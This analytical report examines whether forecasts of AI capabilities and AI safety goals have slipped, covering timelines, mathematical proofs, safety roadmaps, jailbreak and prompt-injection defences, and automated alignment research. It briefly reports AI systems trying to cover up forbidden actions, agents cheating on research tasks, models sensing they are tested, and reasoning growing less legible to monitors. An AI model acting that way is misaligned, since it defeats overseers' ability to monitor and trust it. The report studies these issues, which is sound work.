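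Their group, the AI Futures Project, first moved its forecast dates later. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July, after more data came in. As an example of the slower progress, they had predicted a top SWE-Bench Verified score of 85 percent for mid-2025, and the actual top score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario.

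AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also stopped relying only on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need.

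The sharpest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system and no human researchers would do better than one with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the earliest forecast in the group was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of such a system before 2029.

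Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. They take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that speed-up by November.

If METR's estimate is right, this was a serious underestimate made only three months ahead. But METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the low end the error would be much smaller. The new dates for a superhuman researcher are not evidence that capabilities arrive early, because no such system exists yet. Only the group's 2025 predictions can be scored, and they mostly overestimated the pace of progress.

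### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest cases of AI capabilities arriving earlier than forecast are in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of the subject. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider this normal for work at this level. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

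One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a response from the mathematician Tim Santens, who had thought such a proof "complete science fiction".

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

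Häggström (2026) points out in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen* that even people who had watched the October results did not expect the solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Metaculus forecasters had put it in the 2040s as recently as July and in 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many of them don't update their forecasts continuously, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and so is the Navier–Stokes problem, to which OpenAI released a solution in September 2026.

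The run extends beyond a few famous cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

As with driverless cars, whether the forecast was early or late depends on the definition. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI system to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting before it began to outpace him, so a strict judge might not count the Riemann proof. Under a looser definition, the proof came years earlier than the median forecast.

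Some people may now be overreacting. In the week after the proof, a prediction market's odds that someone would resolve the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low, but called the jump an overreaction.

### Forecasts that were far too early

In 1957, alongside his forecast about chess, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. A program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s, in 1996. That was 39 years after the prediction, a delay ratio of 3.9. If only results as important as those of 2026 count, the ratio is 6.9. AI researchers therefore expected much the same milestone far too soon in 1957 and far too late in 2023.

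Broader predictions from the period did worse. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. Neither prediction came close to being met on time.

Promises about AI agents for 2025 were more modest. In January of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that such personal assistants struggled to gain widespread use. Programmers adopted agents much faster, and by September Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million. Altman's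 forecast was roughly right about programming but premature about most other office work.

*AI 2027* was more accurate on this point, although progress in 2025 was slower than its numerical forecasts. It predicted that the agents of 2025 would be "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable".

### Why the misses go both ways

Part of the explanation is that many capability milestones require only one success, on a problem with a checkable answer. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9 percent. It fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. A travel assistant that booked 6 percent of trips correctly would be useless, but a mathematician can discard the failures and keep the proofs. At a 6 percent success rate, a model that tries 50 problems has a 95 percent chance of solving at least one.

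Checkable answers also give developers something to train on, and Redwood Research's forecasts reflect this. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 the 50 percent horizon will be years or even decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On METR's less selective tasks, the horizon was about a week in November. That same month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability.

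Checkability can't explain everything, though. A computer can mark the answers on SWE-Bench Verified, yet both the 2025 survey and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on it. Forecasters underestimated revenue, even though it isn't a test with checkable answers. People pay for tools whose mistakes they can catch, so AI can also become useful earlier than forecast.

A simpler explanation is that people expect linear growth when the growth is exponential. Suppose a time horizon has just grown from 2.5 to 5 hours in six months. Someone who expects another 2.5 hours every six months will forecast 10 hours in a year, but two more doublings give 20. The computing power behind AI models has grown three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons used to grow at about the same rate, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better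 than a simple formula that extended the current trend, although that result covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI.

This explains the early misses better than the later ones. Cotra did extend the exponential trend and allowed for some acceleration, but horizons started doubling about every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this happened without faster growth in computing power, and attributes the speed-up to a shift towards reinforcement learning. The analysis predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. Computing power may also help less with dependability. Narayanan told Cotra in their 2025 debate that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

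Forecasters may also have become too cautious because earlier hype embarrassed the field, but there is little direct evidence for this. Levermore found that earlier dates would have worsened the score of the researchers in the 2016 survey, whereas they would have improved it if the researchers had been overcorrecting. The participants in the 2022 tournament were not cautious about technology in general, since they expected far too much carbon capture. They could still have been wary of AI in particular, but none of these studies asked them why.

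The forecaster's motives matter too. Companies announce dates to attract money and customers, and The Economist, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims are made "with at least one eye on marketing". Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave that about a 6 percent chance. That date hasn't passed yet, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its own forecast much closer to it.

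The effect of who made a forecast is hard to separate from the effect of what it was about, because companies mostly promise products while neutral forecasters mostly answer questions about benchmarks. The exceptions suggest that both matter. The neutral tournament forecasters predicted carbon capture, which had to work at scale, too early. But Rodney Brooks, who was not selling robotaxis, predicted that driverless taxis would arrive years later than they did. The two effects could be separated if AI companies published dated forecasts of benchmark scores and neutral forecasters predicted failure rates in real use.

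## Do AI safety and alignment goals slip too?

Some safety and alignment goals slip too, though not always by running late. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its best-known safety goal after ten months, and Anthropic has changed the research programme behind another safety goal. Smaller goals with a clear test of success have a better record, and Anthropic finished one of them almost three months early.

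The table lists 14 dated goals, nine of them from Anthropic's safety roadmap. Anthropic keeps old versions of the roadmap in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A goal counts as met if its owner achieves it by the due date, and late if the date passes first. It counts as abandoned if the owner drops it without setting a new dated goal, and redefined if the owner replaces it with a different aim.

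| Goal | Set | Due | Was "done" defined? | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" | July 2023 | July 2027 | Loosely | Abandoned in May 2024 |
| Anthropic: interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | "By 2027" | No | Research redefined, goal still open |
| xAI: a revised safety framework | February 2025 | May 2025 | Yes | Late, published in August 2025 |
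| EU: technical standards for high-risk AI | May 2023 | April 2025 | Yes | Late |
| EU: legal duties for high-risk AI take effect | 2024 | August 2026 | Yes | European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
| Anthropic: begin "1-3 project(s)" in advanced security | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Yes | Met by 2 April |
| Anthropic: a "comprehensive internal report" on data retention | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Yes | Met on 29 March |
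| Anthropic: "a set of ambitious policy proposals" | February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Loosely | Met by 8 July |
| Anthropic: systematic checks that Claude's training and behaviour fit its constitution | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Partly | Partly met, then abandoned |
| Anthropic: find weaknesses in its filters as well as outside testers do | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Met on 6 October |
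| Anthropic: an inventory of what extreme security would require | April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Yes | Late, finished on 30 September |
| Anthropic: a prototype that checks which model produced an output | April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Yes | Met |
| Anthropic: investigate attacks "with minimal or no human involvement" | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Loosely | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: central records of "all our critical AI development activities" | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Loosely | Not yet due |

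Fourteen goals are too few to estimate a rate of slippage, and they are far from a random sample. Ten are Anthropic's, mainly because it publishes its old goals, and it judges for itself whether it has met them. Anthropic also writes in its safety policy that it intends its roadmap goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable", so it ought to meet more of them than a team working on an open research problem would. The OpenAI goal is in the table because it is famous. The table does not include goals that companies set privately and missed.

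### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Its task was to solve alignment for superintelligent AI, which means getting systems far more capable than people to reliably act as intended. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. It also said that a solution would have to convince other researchers. This defines success more clearly than many research goals do, but it doesn't settle what happens if the researchers disagree.

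Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the share it was promised.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't technically missed its deadline, but it would be odd to call the goal pending when the company has stopped working on it. Because OpenAI stopped early, the goal isn't evidence that alignment research takes longer than planned. After the team ended, Leike continued to pursue the idea at Anthropic, where he has worked on AI agents that do alignment research.

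### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the company a goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*).

The 2027 date was a target more than a forecast. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the essay that announced it, Amodei bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, and worried that powerful AI might arrive sooner. It is also hard to judge whether the goal has been met. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end, "most" requires a list of all the problems being counted, and "reliably" might mean 90% of the time or 99.99%.

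Researchers have made progress since then. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the words must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity, but not its written output, indicated that it was in a test. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

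On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

The team's reasons are mostly about need. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. Reading what a model writes is also becoming a worse way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Feasibility also mattered, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved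 difficult, while translating internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

This is a clear case of redefinition, but the team gave up full understanding only as its main focus, and that aim never had a date. Amodei's dated goal was to detect most problems. The new work is closer to that than the old work was, so the change may improve the odds of meeting it. If "by 2027" means by 1 January, though, Anthropic is about to miss the goal, since a tool that reliably detected most problems would presumably be fit to serve as a main defence.

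Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly. Two leading teams have lowered the same ambition, which is some evidence that the full problem is harder than they had hoped. But the teams read each other's work, so they may have influenced each other.

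### Promises in safety frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separates what the company expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. Version 3.0 also introduced the roadmap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the roadmap contains "public goals" and not commitments. His objection is fair, but the table can't reflect it because the promise to pause had no due date.

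The first roadmap had eight goals. By December 2026 Anthropic had completed four and retired one, and three were still in progress. It marked two of the four complete after their due dates, one a day late and the other seven days late.

The most clearly defined of these goals concerned the filters that stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and wanted an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders together. Anthropic compared its automated system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of filters for biological weapons. The system beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic had allowed 316 days for the goal and took 229, a delay ratio of 0.72.

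The security inventory had the longest delay on the roadmap. Anthropic set the goal on 2 April with a deadline of 15 May and finished on 30 September, taking 181 days instead of 43, a delay ratio of 4.2. In May it had moved the deadline to 30 September, and it met that new date. It said it had moved resources to another security goal that it thought would do more good, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the inventory was. In the same update, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

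The goal that Anthropic retired was the only one under "alignment". It had three main parts, and they fared differently:

| Part | Anthropic's confidence beforehand | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check a sample of training data against Claude's constitution, the public statement of how Claude should behave | Moderate | Done, then stopped because it found nothing that other reviews had missed |
| Use interpretability when assessing new models | Moderate | Done in all recent assessments |
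| Test its own safety arguments thoroughly, for example on models made to misbehave | High | Done, but less extensively than intended |

Anthropic fell short in the area where it had been most confident. One case can't show that it is badly calibrated, but the shortfall was in its work to prove itself wrong. Anthropic said it needed time to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective. The October version of its roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment.

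Nearly all the goals that Anthropic met required it to write, choose or build something. None required it to keep a system's failures below a stated level. Even the filter goal measures how well Anthropic finds holes, not how few are left. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against a broader goal, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) with a section headed "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". Without a list of the problems, nobody could set a date for this broader goal or tell when the company had reached it.

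Elon Musk's company xAI missed a much easier target. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said a revised version would follow within three months, but the revision took about six.

### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The law came into force in August 2024, and most of these requirements were to apply two years later. Companies would mainly show that they complied by following technical standards. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these standards by April 2025, but they weren't ready in time.

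In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The first date would lengthen the wait from 24 months to 40, a delay ratio of 1.7. The Commission gave the missing standards as its reason, but it also wanted to reduce the burden of regulation, and companies had lobbied for a delay. A postponed law is weak evidence about how long technical safety work takes, but it does show one late piece delaying everything that depends on it, as can happen in a large software project.

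### Attacks on AI systems

Researchers identified one safety problem long before today's chatbots existed and still haven't solved it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that altering a picture too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. On a standard set of small photographs altered to fool the network, the best defended network of 2017 labelled about 45 percent correctly. By 2024 the best figure was about 74 percent, while ordinary networks labelled about 99 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The failure rate under attack therefore fell from about 55 to 26 percent in seven years, a gain of about a third of a nine.

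Language models have two related weaknesses. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does something its developer forbade. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction that someone planted in a web page, email or other material it reads. Researchers demonstrated prompt injection publicly in 2022. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams.

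Defences often look much better in their first tests than they turn out to be. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. When attackers adapted to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time. The original tests were like demos because the people who built each defence had also chosen the attacks.

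The rule of three also fails against an attacker, since attacks are not a random sample of ordinary use. If a filter stops 99.9 percent of harmful requests, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse whatever worked. For the travel assistant, 30,000 error-free bookings on ordinary websites provide very little evidence about how it would handle a website that a thief designed to fool it.

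Developers can make successful jailbreaks rarer and harder, but proving that none remain is more difficult. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86 to 4.4 percent, an improvement of more than one nine (a tenfold cut in failures). Amodei wrote in his interpretability essay that the only way to discover a jailbreak is by trial. Anthropic still says in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

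### AI agents that do alignment research

The best evidence that safety work could speed up is an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results.

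The score was the share of the gap between baseline and perfect performance that a method closed, (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline), combined across three to five tests. If a model behaves well on 60 percent of a test and training raises that to 94 percent, the method has closed 85 percent of the gap. The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent, depending on the problem. If test scores are treated as success rates, those methods added between about 0.1 and 1.4 nines.

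For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, though it covered only three standard tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human researcher.

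Another experiment came closer to OpenAI's 2023 plan. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The weaker model achieved most of what the company's own process did, at least on problems that benchmarks can measure.

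The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Anthropic's study also leaves out failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

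### Who can tell good safety research from bad?

Chen and colleagues picked problems where a test can show whether a fix works. Much alignment research has no such test, so somebody has to judge whether an idea is good. They give the example of finding out what a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automating such work can be dangerous, because people may fail to notice the agents' mistakes.

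Even measuring an agent's judgment is hard. Suppose a model picks the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs and agrees with expert verdicts on 60 of them. The margin of error is about ten points, so the model may be little better than chance. If other experts would agree with those verdicts only three times in four, many of the pairs must be close, and even a perfect score might not mean much. The August study did not test this kind of judgment, because benchmarks determined which methods worked.

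Carlsmith is more hopeful about this obstacle in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He argues that AI agents could do a lot of experimental work on the methods for evaluating research, which would make it safer to hand over the rest. The August study supports the first step, since agents can clearly run useful experiments, but nobody has shown that this work would make the handover safer.

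### Why might safety goals slip?

A shortage of researchers is one explanation. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, because there are far more promising directions than people to follow them. In their experiment, AI agents studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents closed 97 percent of the remaining performance gap in 800 hours of research for about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Such cheap agents will probably ease the shortage of people first where success is easy to measure, and leave good judgment scarce elsewhere.

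Safety work also tends to come late in the schedule, as testing does in software projects, because nobody can finish assessing a model before it exists. When Anthropic set its alignment goal, it warned that interpretability work on new models risked "taking longer than initial release dates". If that happens, a company can release the model with less checking or hold it back. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), and Amodei said the wait could grow if progress by January wasn't good enough. If Anthropic had cut the safety work short instead, outsiders might have seen no delay.

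Safety researchers have cut average failure rates quickly when they had a benchmark to work on, but they have made much slower progress against attackers who adapt. The best explanation is that a defense has to cover the worst case. An AI system can be a major achievement if it solves 6 percent of open mathematical problems, but a filter that stops 94 percent of attacks still leaves a determined attacker plenty of chances.

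It is harder to say whether safety problems are more difficult in themselves. The five goals in the table that Anthropic met all had results it could check off. Of the two that aimed at an open scientific problem, one was abandoned and the other redefined. But those two also had much longer deadlines, which left more time for managers, budgets and opinions to change. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a goal's difficulty from that of its length or vagueness.

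The systems that safety goals are meant to control also keep changing, a problem that projects like bridges and payroll systems mostly don't have. Reading a model's written reasoning was a useful check on earlier models but is less useful on the newest ones, so a method that is ready one year can be inadequate the next. The date by which safety work is needed can also move. Anthropic thinks its systems might fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have achieved most of its roadmap by then. If such systems arrive sooner than planned, safety work finished on schedule could still come too late.

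## Which past projects are a fair comparison for AI?

No single class of past projects suits every AI forecast. Earlier software and AI products are usable precedents for an AI agent that does routine office work, but there are at best partial precedents for a claim that a superhuman AI system is aligned.

### One project, many averages

Suppose the builders of the travel assistant expect to need 12 months to make it dependable. If it overruns by the same proportion as the typical public-sector IT project, it will take about 15 months. The same calculation gives 19 months based on Sergey Brin's forecast for self-driving cars, and more than five years based on Elon Musk's 2015 promise of full autonomy. It gives less than two months based on AI researchers' 2023 forecast for proving publishable theorems, which was too pessimistic. The assistant is a software project, an AI product and a public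 promise, and the records don't show which description matters most.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different averages, so the forecast depends on which class you pick. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects any account of probability that can guide decisions, not just those that define probability as a frequency.

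A narrower class can give a worse forecast because it contains fewer projects. Suppose delays have a standard deviation of 60 percentage points. The average of *n* past projects then has a standard error of 60/√*n*, which is 3 points for 400 loosely similar projects and 20 points for nine very close ones. If the true average of the large class is 30 points away from the right figure for the assistant, a forecast based on that class has a typical error of √(30² + 3²), or about 30 points, and the nine close projects give a better forecast. If it is only 10 points away, the 400 do better. The forecaster has to guess how far off the large class is.

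*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the reference class problem is easier to handle for someone who makes many predictions at once. A firm that forecasts 500 software rollouts can check whether about half of them finish by the median date it gave, both overall and for each kind of customer, and correct its method if they don't. Someone making a single forecast can't check it this way. Even with many forecasts, statistical tools can't determine the right probability for any one rollout.

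### Hanson and Yudkowsky

By 2005, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, were arguing about whether AI has a reference class at all. Part of their argument was about a textbook project of Daniel Kahneman's, which *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) retells. Kahneman and some colleagues agreed that the book would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the one member with real experience how long such books usually take. He couldn't recall any that took less than seven years, and about 40 percent were never finished. The team carried on regardless and took eight years.

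Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, accepted that the outside view worked for Kahneman, because the class of comparable projects was obvious and an expert could say what had happened to other teams. But he thought no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. He argued that anyone who made up a class after thinking about the question would pick one that gave the answer they already had in mind, and would only be "selecting analogies".

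Hanson (2005) thought this standard was far too strict. He had suggested collecting past predictions of events that people called unprecedented, then checking how many came true and when. Yudkowsky asked why he had chosen that class and not, say, predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that forecasts based on the details of a case are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement".

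Hanson later proposed his own class, the rare moments when growth sped up. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, that of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that the next phase would double every one to two weeks. The three past jumps sped up doubling by factors of about 150, 270 and 57. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three to fourteen weeks, so even people who accept the class can disagree about the forecast.

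In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky criticized another writer for dismissing the idea of self-improving AI because it belonged with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky said he could just as well group it with the origin of life and the start of human design, and predict enormous change. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side can find a class that supports its own view and nobody can tell who is right until the event happens.

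He contrasted this with a case where the outside view clearly works. Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before as well. Each new essay is similar enough to the earlier ones that their finishing times are a good guide. *The Outside View's Domain*, an earlier post, opens with a much weaker inference from Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates argues that since sleeping leads to waking and waking to sleeping, death must lead back to life.

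Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection and had spent much time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. He described a continuum from outside views, which rely on surface features whose value is widely known, to inside views, which rely on longer chains of reasoning about hidden causes. He questioned whether Yudkowsky's preferred abstractions, "intelligence" and "self-improving", were appropriate, and asked him to look at the track record of others who had tried to use them.

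Hanson is right that a crude comparison can beat detailed reasoning. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a formula that extended current trends did as well as individual forecasters. But those trends came from repeated measurements of the same thing, which is close to Yudkowsky's barrel example. Yudkowsky has the better argument about when advanced AI will arrive. The proposed reference classes share few features with AI, and the forecasts they produce range from "never" to an economy that doubles every fortnight. Hanson's own outside view also led him away from a cautious middle position. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. That forecast hasn't failed yet, but it looks much less likely after the results of 2026.

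### Too many methods under one name

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, has argued that people should stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant reference class forecasting, but he found people also using it for trend extrapolation, averages of several methods, deference to experts, corrections for a suspected bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He roughly estimated that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

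Kokotajlo worried that people were trusting other methods because of good evidence that applied only to reference class forecasting. Someone who says "projects run late, so I'll double my estimate" is correcting for a bias, but the factor of two comes from intuition. He recommends that forecasters name their method, so that listeners know to ask which cases they used and why.

One reader replied that most people already make clear which kind of outside view they mean, and that without the term they might fall back on even worse inside views. But Kokotajlo's advice is easy to follow and would clear up some confusion about AI. METR's doubling times are a trend, while the table of construction overruns is a reference class, and the trend could continue for years even if every AI product reached customers late.

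### Is any project really unique?

Bent Flyvbjerg thinks that people give up on comparisons much too easily. He uses the term "uniqueness bias" for the habit of seeing one's own project as one of a kind. *The Uniqueness Trap*, which he wrote with Budzier and colleagues, describes a manager at a logistics company who gave his project the maximum score for uniqueness. The manager was installing a standard warehouse package that the company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites, but he considered the project unique because nobody had used the package in the Czech Republic before.

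Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects how far they agreed, from 1 to 10, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. On the fitted line, a project rated 1 finishes about 6 percent under budget and a project rated 10 finishes about 38 percent over. They also report that the chance of an extreme overrun, 76 percent or more, rises from 1 percent at the bottom of the scale to 37 percent at the top, although their published coefficients give about 30 percent for the top.

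The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or higher. For each of the 59, they found a similar project in the same organisation or industry. Of the 23 projects rated 9 or 10, 18 replaced old computer systems.

The study provides little evidence about delays. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no link between perceived uniqueness and lateness among the 108 projects with schedule data. The managers rated uniqueness after their projects had ended, so some may have judged a project unique because it had gone badly. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its analysis can't rule this out, but the later article calls uniqueness bias the statistical cause of the overruns, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

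The study also can't show that unprecedented projects don't exist. Companies replace old computer systems all the time, so a sample of completed corporate IT projects was unlikely to contain anything new to the world. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also asked hundreds of managers on their courses for a truly unique project and say that no one produced a convincing example. But almost anything has a forerunner if the comparison is loose enough, as text messaging does in the telegraph and the fax machine. A forecaster needs a forerunner whose record helps predict when the new project will be finished.

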